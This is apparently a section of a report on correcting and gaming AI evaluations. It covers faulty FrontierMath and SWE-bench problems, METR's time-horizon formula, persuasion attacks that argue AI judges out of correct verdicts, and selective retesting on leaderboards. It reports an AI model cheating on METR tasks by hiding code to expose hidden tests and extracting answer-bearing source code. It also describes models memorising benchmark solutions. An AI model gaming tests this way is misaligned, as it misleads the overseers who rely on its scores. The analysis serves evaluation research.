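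A lab can also use consequences to check its overseers rather than to reward the agent. It could have overseers predict which functions will fail, train the agent on those predictions, and compare a sample of them with the failures customers report months later. If an overseer misses half of the failures, the lab can give that overseer's approval less weight. The agent might regain some influence over its training this way, because an agent that hides failures also makes a careless overseer look accurate. The lab should therefore include functions written by people or by other models in the sample.

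Waiting is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a lab has 10,000 agent runs to grade, and its graders would mislabel 5% of them today but only 1% after a month of further checks. Waiting would avoid 400 wrong labels. At $200 of harm per wrong label, the lab should wait if the delay costs it less than $80,000. It can reduce that cost by training on other data in the meantime and holding back only the runs it has reason to doubt.

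## Rescoring evaluations when the test was wrong

Evaluation verdicts are usually easier to correct than training labels, because no model has learned from them. If the organizers of the postage benchmark decide that ten parcels were too few, they can test every stored function on a hundred more and publish new scores. But people may already have chosen, released or restricted a model because of its old score. A faulty test also affects every model that took it, much as Horizon affected hundreds of convictions.

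### FrontierMath and its 147 faulty problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, run by the research organization Epoch AI. A program checks each answer, typically a large number or a symbolic expression. Epoch developed the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, and experts reviewed every one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch also estimated the error rate at 7%. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported that Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

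In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but waited for people to check them before publishing new scores. Version 2 came out on June 12. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so 42% of the original 350 had been faulty.

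That is about eight times the first estimate. If the error rate was this high in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. They may have missed so many because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. An error rate based on second reviews leaves out every error the reviewers miss, so it has the same weakness as one based on successful appeals.

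Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported scores of 50% and 38% on the uncorrected version. The difference between the two records reflects both better models and a better test.

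Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting company, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35.4% on the original version to 72.5% on the corrected one. Leaving out the two problems that Epoch has made public, the model answered roughly 17 of 48 problems correctly before the correction and 30 of 41 after it. Epoch had corrected 12 problems in that tier, so the corrections explain the 13 or so extra right answers only if the model solved practically all of the corrected problems. Luck or different settings may also have contributed, as the scores come from different leaderboards.

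The faulty problems had also distorted a conclusion about the limits of AI. In October 2025, Epoch found that models had solved 57% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once across 127 runs. Epoch guessed that more runs would raise this to 70% at most, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But version 2 changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, which means that only about 57% had been sound. The two percentages may match by coincidence, since a model can sometimes guess what a faulty problem was supposed to ask, but faulty problems may still explain much of the apparent limit.

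By late September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on the corrected Tier 4, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In the original version, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty, so even a perfect model might have scored only 62%. If the faults had not been corrected, Epoch could have kept using the test for years without realizing that it no longer separated the best models.

### SWE-bench and its replacement

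SWE-bench Verified was itself a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, which took its problems from real software projects. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of those problems, three engineers to a problem, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a second check of 138 of these, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they found.

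OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test:

- About 49 had tests that were too narrow and rejected working solutions. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentions. A programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
- About 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for things the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
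- About 7 had other flaws.

The 16% is a minimum because OpenAI examined only problems that a model often failed. That is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but not tests that accept wrong code. Rajan's smaller audit, described earlier, found many of the second kind.

The benchmark's other problem was that models had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Better tests and rescoring can't remove this advantage, because a remembered solution is correct code that any fair test will accept. OpenAI therefore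 recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less leakage.

Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that an automated screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be flawed (27.4% of the public tasks). Five experienced developers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 to be flawed (34.1%). In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

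The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 65% by chance because both called most of the tasks flawed. If the 74% refers to whether each task was flawed, then about 187 tasks were rejected by both reviews and about 262 by at least one. Someone rescoring the benchmark could defend removing anywhere from 26% to 36% of it, and the screen may have missed other flawed tasks.

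The top score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. A model that failed all 200 flawed tasks could have scored at most about 73%, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some tests were so shallow that incomplete solutions passed, and some models had copied the solution from the project's history. Rescoring that only credited models for unfair fails would have left these passes in place.

The analytics company Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents because models could game it. On the new index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Correcting FrontierMath had left the ranking mostly intact, probably because wrong answer keys lowered every strong model's score. Copying, by contrast, helps only the models that do it. A benchmark with many errors can therefore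 still rank models well, but only if the errors affect them about equally. OpenAI named no replacement this time and called on the industry to build new tests.

### How METR corrected its time horizons

A fault can also lie in the formula that turns passes and fails into a score. To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, METR uses about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It times people on some of the tasks and estimates the rest. Each model typically attempts every task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

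$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with $h$ = 10 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6 succeeds at 50% of ten-hour tasks and about 80% of one-hour tasks.

Until March 3, 2026, METR's program chose $h$ and $\beta$ to maximize

$$10 \times (\text{how well the curve fits}) - \beta^2$$

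The last term is a regularization penalty, which statisticians often add to keep a curve from following random noise. Here it pushed $\beta$ toward zero and made every curve slightly too flat. This mattered most for strong models. They pass most of METR's tasks, so their results determine the left side of the curve, and the point where it falls to 50% depends heavily on the slope. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is 10.1 hours with $\beta$ = 0.60 and 8.4 hours with $\beta$ = 0.65.

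Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The correction needed only the recorded passes and fails.

METR also tried other reasonable methods, and some changed the results more than the mistake did. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks that METR keeps private. A few public tasks in AI research caused nearly all the gap, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. In another check, METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve fitted to its results no longer had to be flat enough to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks.

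When a mistake is corrected, the new result should replace the old one, since nobody has a reason to prefer the old formula. A result from a different but equally reasonable method should appear next to the main one, so readers can see how much the result depends on the method. Most of these alternative methods give results within METR's published margins of error, which often extend from half the estimate to double it.

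### Three results from one set of runs

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, a problem that no better formula could solve. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR had to decide how to count these attempts. Suppose a model tries a 16-hour task eight times, with two honest passes, three honest failures and three successful cheats:

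- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%.
- If METR discards the attempts with cheating, it is 2 out of 5, or 40%.
- If cheating counts as success, it is 5 out of 8, or 63%.

Small differences like these on the longest tasks have a large effect on the curve. METR reported these results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
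|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's longest tasks take under 30 hours, so the two larger figures are extrapolations far beyond its data. Discarding the runs with cheating also left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why that interval reaches 11,400 hours.

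Counting cheating attempts as failures shows how often the model completes a task within the rules, but probably understates what it could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes shows how often it gets the required output by any means. Discarding them probably makes the model look too capable, because it likely cheats more when it is stuck, and many of the discarded attempts would otherwise have been failures. If the model cheated at random, discarding them would be a fair compromise.

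METR could publish all three figures because it had labeled the cheating separately from the outcome. If it had recorded only "fail" for each case of cheating, nobody could have calculated the other two figures without rereading the transcripts.

### What a lab needs to keep

Stored outputs are enough to correct a score if the grader was wrong, but a faulty problem may require running the models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults that Epoch found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the old answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. The other was in the problem itself, which meant the models had answered the wrong question. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two solved it.

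Models below 10% kept their old result. This saved work and could lower each of their scores by at most one problem in 48, or about 2 percentage points. A fixed cutoff also prevents an evaluator from choosing which models get another try, though developers have other ways to retest selectively.

If a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can run it again, so its score on the old version of a test may be the only one it ever gets. Deleting old scores would then make long-term comparisons impossible. Epoch keeps the old FrontierMath page online with "v1, old" in its title, and the changelog for version 2 links to it.

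A benchmark's version number has to cover the test setup as well as the questions. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on FrontierMath and raised the version number from 1.0 to 1.1, although the problems were the same. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", records a similar change in February 2026, when better software for running the agents improved scores significantly. Epoch called this version 2.0.0, retested the most important models, and left older results out of its default chart. Without the version number, a reader might have mistaken the higher scores for progress in AI.

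The grader needs a version number too. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, graded the same answers to 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place among five models. The judges also disagreed more on harder problems, where differences between the best models are most likely to appear.

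A lab that wants to be able to correct a score should keep the full outputs, the exact questions and answer key, the grader, and the software and settings it used. It should also publish a dated changelog. When the lab changes only the answer key or the grader, it can rescore every model and pay only for regrading the saved outputs, though this may still be expensive if humans do the grading.

### Sorting disagreements by their cause

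Before rescoring anything, a lab has to find out what went wrong. A disagreement between two graders shows only that at least one of them made a mistake or that the question was unclear.

Ballon and colleagues had two mathematicians examine 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14 of them, the dataset itself was wrong. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. In one of the 14 cases, the answer key listed four pairs of numbers but omitted others. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, and Omni-Judge marked it right. The newer judge marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the key. A lab that always accepted the verdict of the newer, more accurate judge would have missed the error in the key.

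Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a routine for such cases. They work at Meta, and their system evaluates AI agents that talk to a business's customers:

1. An AI judge and a human reviewer grade the same conversation without seeing each other's verdict.
2. If they agree, their verdict stands.
3. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer reads both verdicts and the judge's reasoning, and decides.
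4. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.
5. The team sorts each disagreement by its cause and corrects the label, the guidelines or the judge.

The cause also determines how much of the old evaluation a lab can save:

| Cause | Example | Repair | Are the stored outputs still usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | The answer key leaves out correct pairs of numbers | Correct the key | Yes |
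| Unclear specification | The task describes one bug but the tests check three | Rewrite the task, or test only what it asked for | Only if the task stays the same |
| Judge error | The judge doesn't recognize two equal fractions | Improve or replace the judge | Yes |

Luo and Gao keep version numbers for the reference labels as well, because experts sometimes revise them.

A grader's score is its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, so a perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. The AI judges had been in production for more than a year before anyone measured how well they detected failures caused by the agent's own limitations. They scored −0.022, slightly worse than guessing, even though every measurement of the separate parts had looked acceptable. By the last audit, the score was 0.550, compared with 0.611 for people working with the judges' help.

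A lab that knows these rates can correct an overall score without regrading anything. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failed conversations and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, and reports failures in 32% of conversations. If the true failure rate is $p$, then

$$0.32 = 0.20 + (0.80 - 0.20)\,p$$

so $p$ is 20%. The same judge also makes progress look smaller than it is. If the agent improves and the true rate falls by 10 percentage points, the reported rate falls by only 6.

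The evidence for the routine comes from one company, and so many things changed at once that Luo and Gao can't say which of them improved the judges. Progress later stopped, and at that point the human reviewers no longer disagreed with the audit, which Luo and Gao treat as a sign that the audit had stopped measuring them. The second step also misses any mistake that the judge and the reviewer share, because cases they agree on never reach the stronger reviewer. A lab should send some of those cases there as well.

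### When a correction crosses a threshold

The Decoder notes that OpenAI uses results from tests like SWE-bench Pro in its safety assessments. Even a small correction to a score near a threshold can change what the developer should have done.

Suppose a lab tests hacking ability with 50 tasks, and its policy requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 60% or more. A new model solves 28 tasks, or 56%, and the lab releases it without the safeguards. Two months later, an engineer notices that three of the tests reject correct solutions. The model had failed all three. The lab runs corrected tests on the stored outputs and two of the solutions pass. This raises the score to 30 out of 50, or 60%, which means the model needed the safeguards when it was released.

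If the lab had removed the three tasks instead, the score would have been 28 out of 47, or 59.6%, and the model would have stayed below the threshold. In general, let $s$ be the old score, $e$ the share of tasks with a faulty test that the model failed, and $q$ the share of those that it passes after the repair:

$$\text{score after repair} = s + eq \qquad\qquad \text{score after removal} = \frac{s}{1-e}$$

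A lab that removes faulty tasks is assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the others. Repairing the tasks shows how well the model does on them, so repair is better when it is possible. The lab should choose the method before anyone calculates which side of the threshold the model ends up on.

With 50 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a 4-point correction is well within chance variation. Neither 56% nor 60% was good evidence about which side of the threshold the model belonged on. The lab could have allowed for this with a margin, such as requiring the safeguards from 50% upward. The model would then have had them from the start, but the lab would also have restricted some models unnecessarily. No reasonable margin would have covered the correction to FrontierMath, though, which seems to have doubled one model's score.

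A lab can look for such errors before the release. On a test of a dangerous ability, a false fail makes the model look safer than it is. To find false fails, the lab only needs to check the tasks that the model failed, of which there are 22 in the example. At two hours per task, an expert could check them all in 44 hours and would probably find the three faulty tests. A lab can also avoid relying on a single score, as METR did when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol.

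If the model is already in use, the lab should first tell anyone who relied on the old score, such as customers, outside evaluators and regulators. It should then retest the model on new and harder tasks, because 60% is only a rough sign of danger. Its options in the meantime depend on how it released the model. If customers reach the model through the lab's own servers, the lab can add the missing safeguards within days. It might monitor for attacks, limit hacking-related requests to verified customers, or take the model offline until the new results arrive.

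If the lab has let people download the model, it can't recall the copies. It can still stop distributing the model, warn the organizations most likely to be attacked, help them fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, and apply the corrected test to its next release. Since these steps are much less effective, the lab should use a wider margin for downloadable models, such as requiring safeguards or a deeper review starting at 40% instead of 50%.

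A correction can also move a model below a threshold, and the lab may then want to remove safeguards. Suppose its policy restricts models with a time horizon of ten hours or more, and a correction like METR's lowers a restricted model from 10.1 hours to 8.4. If the margin of error is half to double the estimate, the true figure could be from about 4 to 17 hours. The lab should correct the record at once, but it would need more evidence before lifting the restrictions.

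## How revisable verdicts, and final ones, can be gamed

A lab whose model scores just above a restriction threshold has a motive to look for corrections that lower the score, but little motive to look for ones that raise it. Most procedures for revisiting verdicts can be gamed in this kind of way. Rules that make verdicts final can also be gamed, by parties who can hide evidence until a deadline passes or study a grader that never changes.

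### Arguing until the judge gives in

If an AI judge can reconsider its verdict in conversation, the losing party can keep arguing. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how well this works on eight language models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers then confronted it with a conflicting answer from another model. They chose the cases so that the first answer was right about half the time and the conflicting answer was right the rest of the time.

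| How the researchers presented the conflicting answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone, in formal wording | 16% | 32% |
| The answer with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| A flat assertion ("The answer should be C") | 76% | 93% |
| Both answers side by side, as a fresh question | 31% | 56% |

All four methods improve accuracy if half the verdicts are wrong, but few graders are that bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and somebody challenges all 1,000 with full reasoning. At these rates, the judge corrects 66 wrong verdicts and overturns about 407 correct ones. By the break-even formula for appeals, such challenges help only if more than about 40% of the challenged verdicts are wrong. The flat assertion also swayed the models more than a full argument did, so a party doesn't need a good case to win.

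Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested two judges from OpenAI's GPT-4o family on 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, but 49% changed when they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, and 74% changed when they said that outside experts disagreed. Where human preferences were available for comparison, 64% of the changes were for the worse. Most of the original verdicts had been correct, and the judges gave up 45% of those, compared with 54% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished good challenges from bad ones.

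In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. Only 19% of verdicts changed, and on balance they did not move toward the chosen answer. These judges seem to give way to contradiction in general. That is still a problem for appeals, because the losing party always contradicts the verdict.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, found the same weakness in nine newer models that judged, for example, whether a text was toxic or a request unsafe. Scripted objections changed 25–71% of verdicts. A second language model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed 62–91%, and 70% of those changes moved away from the correct label. The researchers had picked hard cases. On an unselected sample from one dataset, scripted objections succeeded 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive model succeeded just as often.

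Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine models when the researchers repeated a question or made trivial changes to it, changing 2% of its verdicts. Under sustained pressure, it changed its verdict 44% of the time. A lab that tests a judge only by running it twice will miss this weakness. The weakness matters most when a model in training is the one arguing, because training would then reward whatever wins arguments. Arguing a judge into a new verdict is a form of the influence over later rewards that MONA is meant to discourage.

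### Asking again, or asking somebody else

A party can also resubmit a case without any argument and hope for a different result. Suppose a grader passes 10% of bad answers, a party may try five times, and one pass is enough. If the tries are independent, the chance that a bad answer gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If the rule instead requires at least three passes out of five, the chance falls to about 0.9%. How the lab combines the results therefore matters more than the number of tries. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that, for automatic checks in general, a single accepting run is weak evidence and acceptance by a majority of independent runs is much more reliable.

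However, repeated checks of one answer are rarely independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. In the extreme case, the same 10% of bad answers pass every time and the rest never do, so five tries let through no more bad answers than one try does. If a grader passes 10% of bad answers on average, five tries at the same answers can therefore get at most 41% of them through, the rate for independent checks. Dependence also weakens the majority rule. Iyengar shows that voting makes accepted answers less reliable if it multiplies false passes by more than it multiplies true ones. Voting by real judges met this condition on the mathematics benchmark but not on a science benchmark.

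How much a party gains by asking again depends on the judge and the case. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four AI judges ten times each with the model version fixed and deliberate randomness turned off. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still changed, depending on the judge. For the main judge, the rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on items where its verdict ever changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used closely matched answers and ordinary random settings, and found that 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability. Law has many close cases, and in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that leading models sometimes named different winners when asked an identical question. Asking repeatedly therefore helps most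 when a party has a weak but arguable case.

The party can instead submit a new answer each time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to a developer that samples many answers and trains on whichever ones pass. If right answers always pass and wrong ones pass 10% of the time, false passes make up 9% of all passes on a task the model gets right half the time, and 91% on a task it gets right once in a hundred attempts. Sampling more doesn't change these shares, but it brings more of the hard tasks into the training data, and most passes on those tasks are false.

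A party that can choose its judge can pick one more likely to rule in its favor. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test of AI models on 99 real disputes between customers and a cryptocurrency exchange. The models received the same instructions as the human jurors who had decided the cases. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the same ruling as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the other 11 rulings, ten changed from the customer to the exchange and one changed the other way.

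Nobody asked the same model twice, so the test doesn't measure random instability. It does show a predictable leaning, which is more useful to someone trying to game the verdict. The newer Claude required customers to prove more from the documents they had submitted. A customer allowed to try all three models and keep the best result would win between 15 and 18 of the 99 cases. A company allowed to do the same would win at least 96, and it could win 96 just by naming ChatGPT 5.5 in its terms of service.

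### Testing in private and publishing the best result

Developers can seek new tests of their models as well as new verdicts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month, shortly before it released Llama 4.

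To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain disappears as new users vote on the published model. LMArena also said that any developer may test privately, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

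The overlapping margins are a poor defense, because picking the best of many noisy scores exploits that noise. With a margin of 20 points either way, the standard error is about 10, and the best of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high on average. The argument about new votes is better, because fresh votes remove the luck, although the inflated score may already have appeared in the release announcement. The developer still keeps the advantage of having picked the version that best suits the tastes of the site's voters. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Some of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, an interest they acknowledge.

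Benchmarks with fixed questions never get fresh votes. For these benchmarks, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many versions a developer could test privately before a model's lead lost its statistical support. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model were too small to be convincing even without private testing. Of the three larger leads, the third-ranked model's would lose its support if the developer had tried three or more versions. Hidden retesting therefore matters mainly for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing.

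The same trick works on audits. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, consider a company that keeps 1,000 test items secret and shows auditors a random 10%. If ten items are bad, the sample has a 35% chance of containing none of them. If the company secretly draws five samples and shows the best one, that chance rises to 88%.

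### Revising only the inconvenient verdicts

Overseers can game revision too, even if every correction they make is right. Suppose a model truly solves 500 of 1,000 tasks, and the grader wrongly fails 25 of those and wrongly passes 25 of the others. The errors cancel out, so the score is 50%, which is correct. If the lab then rechecks only the fails and corrects all 25 mistakes among them, it halves the number of wrong verdicts but raises the score to 52.5%, above the model's true rate.

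The lab's staff may do this without meaning to, because people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an error that a less careful team might have kept. A program read an AI judge's verdicts by searching for the word "correct", which also appears inside "incorrect", so it counted every "incorrect" as correct. As a result, a small model appeared to answer every question accurately. The researchers realized this was impossible because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. They had stored the transcripts, so they only had to regrade them.

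Chatbot Arena is an example of an overseer treating models unevenly, although by removing models rather than changing votes. Singh and colleagues found that the site had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, while its official list named 47. Of those 205, 64% had openly available weights. Retiring a model also affects the others' ratings, because the ranking method relies on chains of comparisons between models. This doesn't prove that the organizers meant to favor anyone, and they promised to mark retired models clearly. But outsiders couldn't check the reasons for unannounced removals.

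An overseer can also change the standard and call it a correction. METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of counting cheating. A developer that "corrected" its rule on cheating after seeing the results could have picked whichever figure it liked. A revision is a correction only if the old rule, properly applied, would have given the new verdict. Otherwise the standard has changed, and the lab should apply the new one to every model.

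A change in the standard can be hard to notice when the standard is built into an AI judge. In the 99 disputes, replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 amounted to a stricter burden of proof for customers, even though such a replacement looks like routine maintenance. A lab that replaces a judge should run both versions on the same old cases and check which way the verdicts changed, as well as how many did.

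### What deadlines and fixed graders reward

Making verdicts final stops this relitigation, but it rewards people for withholding evidence until the deadline passes. Suppose a lab makes incident rulings final after 90 days. On day 60, the team that ran an agent finds logs of a break-in that the investigators missed. Reporting them would expose the team to $2 million in cleanup costs, which it can avoid by saying nothing for the remaining 30 days.

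Let $D$ be the cost of disclosure, $q$ the chance that somebody else finds the evidence in time, and $P$ an extra penalty for concealment. Hiding the evidence has an expected cost of $q(D+P)$, so the team has a financial reason to disclose only if

$$P > \frac{D(1-q)}{q}$$

If concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered in the 30 days before the ruling becomes final, the penalty has to exceed $18 million to deter it. If the ruling stayed open and the chance of eventual discovery were 50%, a penalty one-ninth as large, just above $2 million, would be enough.

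The one-year limit on reopening a US civil judgment for fraud creates a similar problem. A lab can do better by not letting anyone who withheld evidence rely on the deadline. This creates some uncertainty for everyone else and leads to disputes over who knew what and when. The lab also has to stop the team from deleting the logs, since a deadline hardly matters once the evidence is gone.

A fixed grader can be gamed in a different way, because everyone it grades has time to learn what raises its scores. *Review Arcade* (2026) tested this on AI-written reviews of scientific papers. A program made superficial edits to the papers, and the overall review score rose for 36% of them. It is unknown whether human reviewers would also have preferred the edited papers.

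Training is a more systematic way to learn what a grader rewards. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result is weak evidence about the live site, which has human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. That is a fair objection to the claim about Chatbot Arena, but the fixed questions and AI judge make the experiment better evidence about fixed graders.

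Frequently replacing a grader limits how much anyone can learn about it, but after each replacement, new results can't be compared with earlier ones. One compromise is to keep the main grader fixed for the length of a project and have a second grader, which the developers never see, check a sample of the work the main one passes. If the main grader's scores keep rising and the hidden grader's don't, somebody is probably exploiting the main one.

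### What each safeguard stops, and what it costs

| Safeguard | Exploit it mainly stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require new evidence or a specific error | Arguing until the judge yields | Shuts out people who are right but can't prove it |
| Limit the number of challenges | Asking again | Makes one bad review permanent |
| Use a different reviewer | Wearing down the first judge | Somebody has to read the whole case again |
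| Audit passes as well as fails | Revising only inconvenient verdicts | Most checks find nothing |
| Fix the criteria in advance | Selective retesting and shifting standards | Rules can't adapt to surprises |
| Publish every revision with its reason | Quiet or one-sided revision | Exposes private test material |

**Requiring new evidence.** Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before changing a verdict, but they haven't tested the idea. Requiring only reasons would probably fail, since Kim and Khashabi's models abandoned more of their right answers when a formal challenge included full reasoning. The party seeking the change should have to produce something a person or program can check, such as a parcel for which the postage function returns the wrong price. The rule should also accept a line in the transcript that the first grader overlooked, even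 though that line isn't new.

**Limiting challenges.** With a 10% false pass rate and independent tries, allowing one retry instead of four cuts a bad answer's chance of passing from 41% to 19%. A limit does less against persuasion, because much of the damage comes from the first challenge. In *Jagged Judges*, a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 32% of two-way verdicts on the first turn and 44% by the tenth. The limit also hurts honest parties. If a reviewer catches 80% of wrong fails, one in five wrongly failed parties will lose its only challenge. The lab also has to recognize repeat attempts under new names, or the limit will bind only people who follow the rules. A fee per challenge avoids a fixed limit but has the drawbacks of appeal fees.

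**Using a different reviewer.** In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, presenting both answers side by side in a new conversation gave the best balance, even though the reviewer was the same model. This didn't help every model. GPT-4o mini abandoned more right answers this way than under a full rebuttal. A different model may still share the first one's blind spots, as Iyengar's results suggest. The lab should assign the reviewer at random so that nobody can choose a lenient one.

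The article on the 99 disputes recommends panels of several models, which would suit its authors' company, a platform where panels of jurors decide disputes. A panel averages out its members' leanings only if they lean in different directions. A majority vote of ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude would have gone to the customer in four to seven cases, at most half as many as Claude Opus 4.7 alone decided that way.

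**Auditing passes as well as fails** is the only safeguard in the table that can find false passes, since nobody appeals them. It also removes the bias in the 1,000-task example. If the lab rechecks passes as thoroughly as fails, it corrects 25 mistakes on each side and the score stays at 50%. When a full recheck is impractical, the lab can recheck the same percentage of passes and fails, chosen at random, and estimate the corrected score from those. As an easy first check, it can look for impossible totals, such as no fails at all from a weak model.

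Karamuk and colleagues propose a strict way to fix an audit's criteria in advance. The company first registers a digital fingerprint of every item with several independent servers, under a name agreed with the auditor. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that nobody involved controls selects the sample. The auditor retrieves the company's registrations from the servers, so the company can't discard an unlucky draw and start again. However, it also can't start again after a genuine breakdown, and with one way of timing the submissions, only 39 of 70 trials completed at all three servers. The method also can't verify anything about items the company never registered.

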